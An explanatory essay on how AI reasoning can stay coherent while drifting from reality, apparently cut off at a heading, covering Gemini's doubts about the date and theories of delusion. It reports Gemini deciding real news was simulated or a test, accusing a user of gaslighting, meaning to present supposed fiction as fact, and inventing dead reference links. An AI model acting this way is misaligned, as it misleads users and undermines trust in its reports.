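# How AI reasoning can stay consistent while losing touch with reality

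## What does it mean for reasoning to be consistent but wrong about the world?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This reasoning can be consistent, with each step fitting the last, and still end with a false description of the model's situation. A correct conclusion doesn't guarantee consistent reasoning either, because a model can make a wild guess that happens to be right.

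Jeff Kaufman describes a mild example involving Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in a blog post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 12, 2026). He asked Gemini who leads the US Department of War, and it searched the web and correctly answered Pete Hegseth. Kaufman then opened the display of Gemini's reasoning. The news items it had found were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. Gemini wrote of them, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

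Gemini reasoned similarly when Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting an episode of a political talk show from the White House. It concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. Its instructions correctly gave the date as February 12, 2026, but Gemini took this as further evidence of a test. When asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered whether the system clock was wrong. Kaufman thinks the model starts out convinced that the year is 2024 and keeps track of everything newer as one large hypothetical. It still "nearly always" reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on its scenarios.

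### Where the doubt about the date came from

Earlier Gemini models had the same trouble. In a Google developer forum thread from about April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users complained that the model blamed newer dates on typing errors or a wrong date on the user's computer. That November, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 without web access. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy could not convince it of the real date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reported that the model accused him of trickery and gaslighting, then accepted the date once it could look things up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. Gemini decided to treat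 it as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because it did not believe that GPT-5 existed.

The fullest follow-up comes from Google itself, where Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team had measured "date confusion" by mid-June 2026. The team gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents from 2026, and had another model count the responses that expressed doubt about the year. It wanted to know which part of training produces the doubt. A model first learns from a large amount of text in pre-training, then from a smaller set of example prompts and responses in supervised fine-tuning. Another model has often written those responses. The researchers took the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model. The date confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the researchers used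 the responses that Olmo's developers had used, or responses from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Much of the effect came from 734 of the 10,000 prompts, those where either the Gemini response or the Olmo response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses on those prompts alone was enough to introduce the confusion, and replacing only those responses was enough to remove it. Deleting the 734 prompts, however, changed almost nothing. The team interprets this to mean that the confusion is consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses, so related behavior in those responses makes up for the deleted prompts.

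Gemini 3 Flash had the same pre-training in all of these runs, so old training data alone cannot explain its doubt about the date. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model how to react when evidence conflicts with its assumption about the year. Gemini may not be unusual in this. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than the rival Qwen did.

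### How a model comes to read its own writing

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes how the model generates text in two stages. First, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. After "The dog jumped over the", Google's example gives "fence" 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The same text always yields the same probabilities. A second procedure then picks either the most likely token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and both stages repeat with the longer text.

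A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces the next word, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, any documents or search results, and everything the model has written so far. If the model randomly samples the word "ledge" while writing a story, the probabilities for the next word become those for a story about a ledge. The model cannot delete the word. It can write that it made a mistake, but the mistake stays in the context, followed by the correction.

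A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or an action. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that it began as a prompting trick in 2022, when people got better answers to simple logic and math problems by asking a model to "think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024. The large companies no longer publish the raw chains, so Kaufman probably read a summary of Gemini's.

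Researchers disagree about how accurately a model's chain of thought reports the process that produces its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Quanta Magazine describes both this result and another group's finding that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in some open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. So although everything a model writes becomes input to what follows, any given sentence may have little influence on it. A model's stated belief is what it says is true, in its chain of thought or in reply to a question, and this may differ from what guides its actions.

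A language model can state one current year while its verb tenses imply another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured the current year in small open models in two ways. They asked the models for the year, and they supplied openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first for which the past tense is less probable. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, it fell within about ten months of the end of the training data on average. The researchers then tried to change both the stated and implied years by naming a different year in the prompt. Across 351 target years, the stated year changed to match in 94.6 percent of cases and the implied year in 1.7 percent.

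According to a copy on the website Tabbit, Google's prompt templates for Gemini 3 Flash contain the line "Remember it is 2026 this year". Nobody has shown that larger models resemble the ones at Stanford, but if they do, a line like that may correct what a model states about the date while an older assumption still affects the rest of its language.

The stakes are higher with agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps and read the results. An agent might search, run a program, read the error message and try again. The results go into the same context as the model's own remarks about them. If a long job fills the context, the text is replaced with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue, which is called compaction. Suppose the summary records, as a finding, that the search results are simulated. The agent then continues with that finding but without the search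 results to check it against.

### Drift, and what it is not

Statements are coherent when they are consistent and support one another, whether or not they are true. A belief is grounded when it depends on evidence from outside the reasoning and would change if that evidence changed. A chain of reasoning drifts when its statements get further from the facts while staying coherent.

Kaufman's examples show drift on a small scale. Gemini began with one false assumption, about the year. To keep that assumption, it had to explain the search results, which it treated as satire in one conversation and as part of a tester's simulation in another. Each explanation was false but made Gemini's overall account more consistent. Yet if the news items had named a different secretary of war, Gemini would presumably have given that name, so its answer was grounded even though the same response gave an ungrounded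 account of where the news came from.

An invented fact is a smaller error than drift because nothing else has to depend on it. A made-up birthday, for example, can be corrected by looking it up. It becomes the start of drift when later steps build on it. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that, on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash made up an answer in 91 percent of the cases where it should have answered "I don't know." Invented facts and drift can occur in the same session. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user who was converting a website with Google's coding agent describes how the agent offered reference links that all led to missing pages, then gave reasons for its claim that 2026 had not happened yet.

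Looping is a different problem, in which the model writes the same passage over and over. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that this may happen if a developer sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, below its default of 1.0. Looping is easy to spot, and it doesn't take the reasoning further from the facts, because repeated text adds no new claims. A chain of reasoning can also go on too long without repeating itself word for word. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this overthinking, meaning redundant reasoning that makes the result worse, and distinguishes it from hallucination, which is plausible but incorrect content.

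Deception requires a model to tell someone something other than what it takes to be true, with the aim of misleading them. Drift doesn't require this, since a model can reach a false conclusion and report it faithfully. The Gemini case doesn't fit this distinction neatly. If the displayed reasoning is a fair guide, the model decided in one conversation that the search results were fabricated, then planned to answer from them as "current reality". It thought it was presenting fiction as fact, but the material was true and the user was correctly informed.

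### The isolation objection

Philosophers were debating whether coherence is enough long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines coherentism as the view that a belief is justified by cohering with other beliefs. This is a theory of when someone holds a belief properly, and most of its modern defenders do not claim that coherence also makes the belief true.

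According to the isolation objection, a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world, like a carefully plotted novel, because coherence relates beliefs only to other beliefs. A companion objection, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls equally notorious, is that for any coherent system we can conceive of others that are just as coherent but contradict it. If coherence were sufficient for justification, all of them would be justified. Gemini could coherently believe either that the year is 2026 and the search results are news, or that the year is 2024 and somebody has fabricated the search results. Every item Gemini retrieved fits both systems, so coherence cannot decide between them.

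Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), replied with the Observation Requirement. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes the central passage, which says that observation should be able, at least in principle, to confirm or refute any claim that a person does not know by pure reason. Coherentists hold that only other beliefs can support a belief, so BonJour has to explain how an observation can count. In his example, a person sees a red book on a desk and believes it is there without inferring this from anything. BonJour calls such beliefs "cognitively spontaneous". In the words that Hauptli quotes, they are "caused from outside the system of beliefs but justified only from within". What justifies the belief about the book is a further belief that spontaneous visual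 beliefs of this sort, in conditions like these, are usually true.

Susan Haack objected in *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) that the requirement is ambiguous. On one reading, the system need only contain beliefs that some of its members come from experience. This is compatible with coherentism, but a novel could also meet it by including a narrator who reports seeing things. On the other reading, some of the beliefs must actually come from experience. This guarantees contact with the world, but where a belief came from is not a matter of coherence. BonJour later conceded that the problem of rival coherent systems returns as long as the only assurance that a system takes in observations comes from the system itself.

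Haack's distinction is useful for models because the two halves can fail separately. The Gemini 3 that Karpathy tested had no web access, so it had only what he typed to set against its training. It was isolated in nearly the literal sense. Kaufman's Gemini did receive reports from outside, but its reasoning lacked the other half, the belief that such input is usually right. Theories of delusion treat this as a matter of precision, the reliability that a mind assigns to an observation. More reflection doesn't make up for lacking either half. In work that Hu and colleagues review, reasoning models that went back over their own steps mostly confirmed them and rarely changed the final answer.

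### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a probability, makes the size of the failure easier to see. Its simplest form uses odds. The prior odds of a claim are how much more probable it is than its rival before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the ones to hold afterwards:

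posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim with a prior probability of 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1. Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which lowers the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent, so the claim is still probably true. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, lowers the odds to 9 to 16, which makes the claim probably false.

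Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the year is 2024, then sees news reports dated 2026. Such reports would almost never appear in an ordinary 2024, so a handful of them should be enough to reject the claim. But the reasoner also thinks that, if the year is 2024, there is a one in four chance that someone is running a test with fabricated news that looks just like the real thing. The reports are then a quarter as probable in 2024 as in 2026, and the odds fall only to 9 to 4. A hundred more reports don't change the odds, because the reports are not independent and a single test would explain them all. The reasoner follows Bayes' rule at every step and still assigns a 69 percent probability to the year being 2024 and the news being fake.

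Gemini's reasoning went further than that. A line giving the date as February 12, 2026 is at least as probable in a real 2026 as in a staged one, so it doesn't support the staged one over the real one. It does support a staged 2026 over an ordinary 2024, but Gemini could count it as evidence of a test only by comparing those two and leaving out the possibility that the date was right. Once that possibility is included, the reasoner with odds of 9 to 4 has about a 31 percent chance of being wrong about the year, and good reason to look for an observation that a staged test would be unlikely to reproduce.

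## How do Bayesian and predictive-processing theories explain delusions?

The reasoner who suspected that the news was fake followed Bayes' rule at every step and still kept a false belief. Since the 1980s, psychologists and psychiatrists have used the same rule to study delusions, which are firm beliefs that a person keeps despite strong evidence against them. Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone's experience departs from shared reality. Psychosis also includes hallucinations, which are perceptions with no outside cause, and it occurs in schizophrenia and several other disorders. The most common delusions are paranoid, such as a belief that the neighbors are planning an attack. Others are very specific, such as Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know well. Some patients don't act on what they say they believe,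 and philosophers disagree about whether all delusions are really beliefs.

Everyone has some false beliefs, and plenty of healthy people hold suspicious or supernatural ones, so falsehood alone doesn't set delusions apart. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes how a person comes to adopt a delusion from why they fail to revise it. Theorists have mostly worked on how delusions form. The review found 74 published models that propose some mechanism for how delusions are maintained, but only two dealt specifically with maintenance.

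### Weighing a prediction against an observation

Most of the recent Bayesian theories of delusion are predictive-processing theories. According to this view, the brain uses a model of the world to predict its next sensory input, and revises the model when the prediction is wrong. The difference between the predicted and actual input is called the prediction error. The model has many levels. Low levels represent things like edges and sounds, and high levels represent objects, other people and what those people want. Each level sends predictions to the level below and receives prediction errors back.

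Some errors should count for more than others. A glimpse of a face in a dark room says little about who is there, so a mismatch with what the person expected shouldn't change much. The brain assigns a precision, or reliability, to expectations as well as observations, and formally it is one divided by the variance. When both are uncertain estimates of a single number, with the usual bell-shaped spread, Bayes' rule gives:

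posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × observation) / (prior precision + data precision)

Suppose a person expects a value of 0 and observes 10. If the prior and the observation are equally precise, the new estimate is 5. If the prior is four times as precise as the observation, the new estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5, or 2. If the observation is four times as precise as the prior, the new estimate is 8. The prediction error is 10 in every case, and the relative precisions determine how far the estimate moves toward the observation.

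The brain has to estimate these precisions, and it can get them wrong. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, compare this to a researcher who underestimates the noise in an experiment and so reports effects that don't exist.

### How trivial events come to need an explanation

Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith set out an influential version of the theory in 2009, and Rick Adams and others developed it in 2013. Sterzer and colleagues, who include all three, call it the canonical account. In this account, the brain in psychosis assigns too little precision to its priors, too much to sensory data, or both, so small mismatches that most people would ignore have large effects. Coincidences and everyday events start to feel full of meaning, and the person becomes convinced that something has changed and needs explaining. Psychiatrists call this state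 delusional mood. It often comes before a full delusion, which then gives the person an explanation.

Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt (2019), in *Models of persecutory delusions*, give the example of a customer who buys bread every morning on the local baker's advice. One day the bread makes the customer very ill, and they treat this as highly reliable evidence about the advice. When the baker confidently recommends the same bread the next day, the customer decides that the baker knows nothing about bread and chooses the other kind. It has a strong, unpleasant smell, so the customer concludes that the baker is trying to poison them. Even when the baker recommends good bread that other people are buying, the customer takes this as confirmation.

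The account also fits some biological evidence. Drugs that block dopamine reduce psychotic symptoms, and an older theory holds that excess dopamine makes unimportant events feel significant. If dopamine helps to signal precision, as many predictive-processing theorists think, both theories describe the same fault. Ketamine, which disrupts a different signaling system that may carry the brain's predictions, can cause psychosis-like experiences in healthy people.

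Visual illusions can test whether priors are weak. Many illusions depend on prior beliefs, so someone with weaker priors should be harder to fool. Dakin and colleagues asked people to compare the contrast of two patches, one of which was surrounded by a high-contrast ring. The ring distorts most people's judgment, but 15 patients with schizophrenia judged the contrast more accurately than healthy people and people with other psychiatric conditions. Poor attention or motivation can't easily explain why the patients did better than the other groups.

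Later results are mixed. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) lists 24 studies that found reduced susceptibility to illusions in schizophrenia or related states, and seven that found unchanged, increased or mixed susceptibility. In one of the 24, with 132 patients, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attention. In another study, 38 patients were more susceptible than healthy people to one classic illusion of size, less susceptible to a second, and no different on a third. Patients in a further study resisted an illusion when they entered the hospital but not when they left, so weak perceptual priors may come and go with the illness. Even a consistent result would not explain how someone who judges a gray patch unusually well comes to believe that the baker is a poisoner.

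### Why the belief then resists correction

The canonical account doesn't readily explain why established delusions persist. Someone who gives too much weight to new evidence should change their mind easily, but people with established delusions don't, and their delusions behave like very precise priors. Sterzer and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and discuss several ways to resolve it.

Priors may be weak at low levels of the brain's model and strong at high ones. If a person's expectations about sights and sounds are unreliable, the brain might compensate by relying more on abstract beliefs, including the delusion, which then shape what the person perceives. In support of this, one study found that people prone to delusions relied less on prior beliefs in perceptual decisions, but not in cognitive ones.

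Priors may also change over time. Delusions are often still open to revision early in psychosis and fixed in people who have been ill for years. Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that evidence is overly precise in the early stage, and that a belief becomes overly precise as the delusion consolidates. At that point, a person who is sure that an adviser means to mislead them will ignore even helpful advice. This is compatible with the division into levels, because the belief that becomes precise is an abstract one about other people's intentions.

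Hallucinations make it harder to argue that priors are weak throughout perception. Powers and colleagues used conditioning to induce hallucinations, and found that people who hear voices were more susceptible than others. The voice-hearers' responses suggested strong perceptual priors, which psychotic patients without hallucinations did not have. So a low-level prior can apparently be too strong in one patient and too weak in another. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that precision may go wrong separately in different senses and at different levels of processing.

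The theory has so many adjustable parts that it may fit any result. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) argues that when data don't match a Bayesian prediction, defenders change the prior or move the explanation to another level. It recommends that researchers specify the prior and the method of inference before they collect the data. This criticism seems fair. The claim that people with delusions have weak priors about what they see and strong priors about what others intend is testable only if researchers say in advance which kind of prior their task measures.

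Other explanations of why delusions persist don't involve unusual precision. In several models that Lincoln and colleagues review, finding any explanation after a period of confusion brings relief, which reinforces the belief. Avoidance could also preserve a delusion, because a person who stays indoors for fear of the neighbors never has the uneventful encounters that might change their mind. Corlett and colleagues suggest that false prediction errors keep reminding the person of the delusion without contradicting it, and that each reminder stores it in memory again, more strongly.

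### A first guess that slower inference doesn't correct

Fletcher has since co-written a critique of the standard account. In *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024) point out that in that account the brain revises a belief step by step until the errors are small, whereas some patients describe a delusion that came to them suddenly and complete, as an obvious truth. It is also unclear why a period of doubt and searching should end in a belief that the person will no longer question.

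Harding and colleagues' proposal uses hybrid predictive coding, a general model of inference with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part has learned from experience which conclusions usually go with which inputs, and produces a first guess in a single step. The slow part refines the guess by reducing prediction errors, and its final conclusion then trains the fast part. Harding and colleagues illustrate the fast part with a puzzle: if 2x = 20, what is x? Most people immediately answer 10. But 0 also works if x stands for a missing digit, since replacing x with 0 gives 20 = 20. People who read the puzzle as algebra find this answer hard to understand until someone explains it.

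The fast part might apply a guess from the wrong setting. For example, a bread knife in a drawer suggests danger in a horror film but not in a friend's kitchen. The slow part would normally correct a guess of danger in the kitchen, because it draws on the prior belief that a friend's knives are harmless. If that prior has become uncertain, as the canonical account proposes, the guess may go uncorrected.

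The slow part can also get stuck. Harding and colleagues compare it to a person walking down into a valley in the dark, who always takes the steepest step down and may end up in a pit on the hillside. Every step from there leads up, so the pit seems to be the bottom. Similarly, someone who makes a mistake in a presentation and sees a colleague smile might conclude that the colleague is gloating. A friendly smile would have looked the same, so the evidence doesn't force the person to revise that conclusion. The fast part then learns to start from gloating, so the person is more likely to interpret the colleague's next ambiguous action as malicious. Over days or weeks, this could produce a fixed belief even if the slow part is working normally.

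The model offers an explanation for why some delusions start suddenly and why they persist, but Harding and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and conceptual. When they wrote, nobody had formally applied hybrid predictive coding to delusions. The knife example also requires a set of learned guesses to choose from, which the original model doesn't have.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

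Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed a different fault, which they call circular inference. Connections in the brain run in both directions, so a message that travels up from the senses can come back down and go up again. Unless the brain cancels these echoes, it will treat them as new information. Jardri and Denève think that inhibition normally cancels them, but partly fails to when excitation is too strong relative to inhibition.

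Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move a person from even odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the brain counts the same evidence five times, as though each were independent, the ratio becomes 2⁵, or 32, and the person is 97 percent sure. The brain can reuse sensory evidence as prior knowledge, which makes people expect what they see, or reuse prior knowledge as sensory evidence, which makes their expectations shape what they see.

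Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested this on 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people. Participants first saw two baskets, whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. Then they saw the lakes, with different proportions of red and black fish, and the fisherman holding a red fish. They marked on a scale how sure they were about which lake the fish came from. The baskets provided the prior and the fish the sensory evidence, so the researchers could compare each response with the one Bayes' rule gives.

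A person who distrusts a source of information should respond to it less strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants, especially the patients, sometimes responded more strongly, which suggests that they were counting the information more than once. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, a model with echoes scored 1,220, compared with 5,293 for a model that only allowed different degrees of trust in the sources and 8,464 for plain Bayes. In the best-fitting model, patients counted the sensory evidence more times than healthy people did, but the two groups did not differ in how much they overcounted the prior. Overcounting of sensory evidence correlated with the severity of symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions.

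The model with echoes also fitted the healthy participants best. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* reports the same result for a sample that included people with autism, and no link between overcounting and autistic traits. Overcounting may therefore be a normal feature of human judgment that is stronger in schizophrenia. The patients also gave the prior less weight, as the canonical account predicts, so the two faults could occur together. The researchers inferred the echoes from confidence ratings and did not observe them in the brain.

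### Side hypotheses that absorb contrary evidence

A belief can survive contrary evidence even when the believer weights and counts that evidence correctly. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) begins with two examples from astronomy. In the early 19th century, Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and calculated that an unknown planet could be pulling on Uranus, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier also explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, Vulcan, and he believed in it until he died. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

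Scientists can only test a theory together with side assumptions, such as the assumption that no other planet is near Uranus. When the combination fails, Bayes' rule divides the blame. Call the theory h and the side assumption a. If an observation rules out the combination and has no other effect, the new probability of the theory is:

P(h | observation) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

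Here P(a | h) is the probability of the side assumption if the theory is true. Suppose an astronomer is 90 percent sure of Newton's theory and, given the theory, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no other planet is nearby. The irregular orbit should lower their confidence in Newton only to 82 percent. If, given the theory, they had been 90 percent sure that no other planet was nearby, their confidence should fall to 47 percent.

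The same reasoning can protect a paranoid belief. Suppose a man gives odds of 99 to 1 that his coworkers are plotting against him. They will appear innocent on 95 percent of occasions if there is no plot, 5 percent if they are careless plotters, and 90 percent if they are careful plotters. At first he thinks that if they are plotting, there is a 10 percent chance they are careful.

On the first occasion his coworkers behave innocently. The probability of this under a plot was 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.135, against 0.95 without one. The odds of a plot therefore fall from 99 to about 14. But innocent behavior is also much more probable from careful plotters than from careless ones, so he now thinks that, if there is a plot, they are probably careful. Each further occasion strengthens that conclusion:

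| Innocent occasions so far | Odds of a plot | Chance that plotters are careful, if there is a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 14.1 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 9.1 to 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 8.4 to 1 | 99.8% |

After this, innocent behavior is only weak evidence against a plot, because careful plotters behave innocently almost as often as innocent people do. Each new occasion lowers the odds of a plot by about 5 percent. It would take 43 occasions in all to bring its probability below 50 percent, compared with two if he had never considered careful plotters.

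People do seem to account for hidden causes in roughly this way. In an experiment that Gershman describes, participants played prospectors choosing between two mines. Some learned that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Participants learned more from finding rocks when the tycoon was interfering, since the tycoon could not have put them there. Gershman is mostly concerned with ordinary beliefs and leaves open whether people are rational in this sense. As an explanation of delusions, the account is incomplete, because side hypotheses do not explain how the man in the example became so sure of his belief that he started at 99 to 1.

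### What the beads task measures

Much of the experimental work on reasoning in delusions uses the beads task. Participants see two jars, one with, say, 85 black beads and 15 red, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter chooses a jar without saying which, then shows beads from it one at a time until the participant is ready to name the jar. Huq and colleagues ran an early version with 15 patients who had active delusions, 15 patients with disorders other than schizophrenia and 15 controls. Many later studies found that people with delusions asked for fewer beads. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* describes this as a bias toward jumping to conclusions, which some researchers define as deciding after two beads or fewer.

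However, two beads can be enough evidence to decide. With these jars, a black bead has a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or about 5.7, so two black beads give odds of 32 to 1. A participant who stops there will be right 97 percent of the time.

Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, list several other reasons why patients might stop early. Patients may misunderstand the instructions, feel under time pressure, or guess early to finish sooner because they have nothing at stake. A more serious problem for the theory is that studies of people with schizophrenia had not shown that those with worse delusions drew fewer beads.

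Baker's team changed the task to deal with these problems. Participants started with $30, paid 30 cents for each bead and lost $15 for a wrong guess. With jars split 60 to 40, guessing after one bead would cost $6 on average, so it made sense to draw more. The task lasted at least 30 minutes, so hasty guessing saved little time. Participants could draw up to eight beads and estimated the probability of each jar as they went along. The analysis covered 24 patients, 11 of them unmedicated, and 21 healthy people.

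Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads, which is the opposite of jumping to conclusions. Their probability estimates also relied more on beliefs they had formed early in each trial. Patients as a group drew fewer beads than healthy people once the analysis adjusted for the severity of delusions, and drawing fewer beads correlated with lower socioeconomic status. So jumping to conclusions may have more to do with schizophrenia in general, or with patients' circumstances, than with delusions. The sample was small, but the reliance on early beliefs fits the strong-prior explanation of why delusions persist. However, those beliefs had formed only a few beads earlier and were about jars that had no personal importance to the participants.

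*Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* compared 30 patients who had delusions with 32 healthy people on neutral and emotional versions of the beads task. Patients' estimates deviated further from Bayes' rule, especially with the harder 60 to 40 ratio, and the size of the deviation correlated with their delusional symptoms. Both groups did worse on the emotional version. However, according to *Delusional Ideation, Cognitive Processes and Crime Based Reasoning*, some recent work suggests that a person's willingness to think analytically, rather than their delusional ideas, predicts how many beads they draw.

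Psychologists have also proposed a bias against disconfirmatory evidence, which Lincoln and colleagues describe as accepting an explanation and then discarding the evidence against it. This is closer to the defining feature of delusions, but on its own it nearly restates the definition. It explains more if it has a cause, and Baker's results suggest one. A reasoner who gives too much weight to early evidence will seem to disregard later evidence, even without a special tendency to reject contrary evidence.

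### Does a delusion need two impairments?

Max Coltheart and colleagues argue that a strange experience isn't enough to cause a delusion. Their two-factor theory works best for specific delusions such as Capgras, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone familiar. Familiar faces normally produce a small bodily response, which is missing in people with Capgras. A man without this response might see that his mother looks right, but not feel what he expects to feel. The missing response is the first factor, and it explains why his delusion is about an impostor. But some people with damage to another part of the brain also lack the response, and they don't believe in impostors. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that people with Capgras have a second impairment, in the right frontal cortex, that prevents them from using new evidence to revise the belief.

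Predictive-processing theorists have replied that a single fault could explain both the experience and the belief. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that imprecise priors would both alter perception and loosen the constraints on how a person explains it. Alternatively, people with Capgras may assign too much precision to the missing response, while people with the other kind of brain damage don't. This would explain the difference between the two groups without a separate impairment in revising beliefs. But Sterzer and colleagues also report evidence that weak priors and overly precise sensory data may have different causes in the brain. If so, there could be two factors, and the remaining disagreement would be over what the second one does.

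### Where the strange idea comes from

In *Delusional Predictions and Explanations*, the philosopher Matthew Parrott accepts that faulty precision may explain why someone stops believing the obvious thing, but argues that it doesn't explain why they adopt a particular delusion instead. Suppose someone who always vacations in Spain goes to Greece this year because Spain has become too expensive. The prices explain why they didn't go to Spain, but not why they chose Greece over Italy or staying home. Similarly, a large prediction error could explain why a man no longer believes that the woman in front of him is his mother, but not why he decides that she is an impostor rather than that she has changed her appearance, that he has a brain injury, or that he doesn't know what is going on.

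A Bayesian could reply that the man already gave the impostor idea a fairly high prior probability. Parrott answers that the theory then has to explain why his prior was that high. Predictive-processing theorists such as Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston hold that experience shapes people's priors over time. That may be true of ordinary beliefs, but it is hard to see how anyone would learn from experience that impostors replace mothers.

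Parrott's other objection is that Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the hypotheses a person is considering. Nobody can consider every possible hypothesis, and most people would never consider this one. He suggests three ways people with delusions might generate hypotheses differently. A filter that normally removes implausible ideas might fail. The person might stop looking too early, which would leave a short list of ordinary explanations and force them to invent new ones when those failed. Or a very strong prediction error might rule out all the existing hypotheses, so that whatever the person thought of next would become a candidate. Parrott admits that none of these explains how the person thinks of the strange idea in the first place.

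Hybrid predictive coding provides part of an answer, since its first guesses come from a person's past experience. Someone who has suffered abuse may have learned to guess that other people mean harm, and childhood trauma is associated with later delusions. This explains delusions of persecution better than delusions about impostors, because few people have ever met an impostor.

In *Counterfactual cognition and psychosis*, Rappe and Wilkinson argue that producing strange ideas may not be unusual, because healthy brains constantly generate scenarios that aren't real. They do this when people plan, imagine or regret, and even when people look at things. On this view, part of seeing an apple as real is having expectations about what would happen if one bit into it. A healthy brain also keeps track of which scenarios describe the actual world. In psychosis that tracking may fail, so that the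 person takes a hypothetical scenario for a fact. If so, a theory of delusions has to explain why a man stopped treating the idea that his mother was an impostor as hypothetical, but not why the idea occurred to him.

Confusing the hypothetical with the actual is one of four breakdowns they describe. A person might also lose access to some alternatives, including the true one, which they compare to accepting in a dream that a 13-year-old girl is a colleague. Or the brain might generate too few alternatives, making the world seem flat and unreal. Lastly, the feeling that something is real might go wrong. The best evidence they cite concerns a shortage of alternatives. Albacete and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia came up with fewer spontaneous "what if" scenarios than healthy people but were just as good at identifying which event would have changed the outcome. This doesn't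 show that patients mistake such scenarios for facts.

One advantage of the proposal is that a failure of tracking can be local. A general fault in precision should disturb everything a person perceives and believes, yet many people with delusions have no hallucinations and still function in much of their lives. However, the proposal overlaps with the precision accounts. Rappe and Wilkinson note that confusing the hypothetical with the actual may closely resemble an older explanation of hearing voices, in which the brain fails to predict a person's own inner speech and so attributes it to someone else. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that the alternatives the proposal treats as missing might be present but have too little precision. Rappe and Wilkinson offer their account as an addition to the precision theories, and do not specify how the brain keeps track of what is actual. Until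 that mechanism is specified, it will be difficult to design an experiment that distinguishes a scenario the brain has mistaken for reality from one to which it has assigned too much precision.

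## How can a model mistake its own words for evidence?

A language model can also mistake a hypothetical for a fact, and the cause is easier to examine than in a brain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) showed that a model can learn its training data perfectly and still treat its own guesses as facts. The paper's argument starts with an example involving a prize and a frog.

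### The prize-or-frog problem

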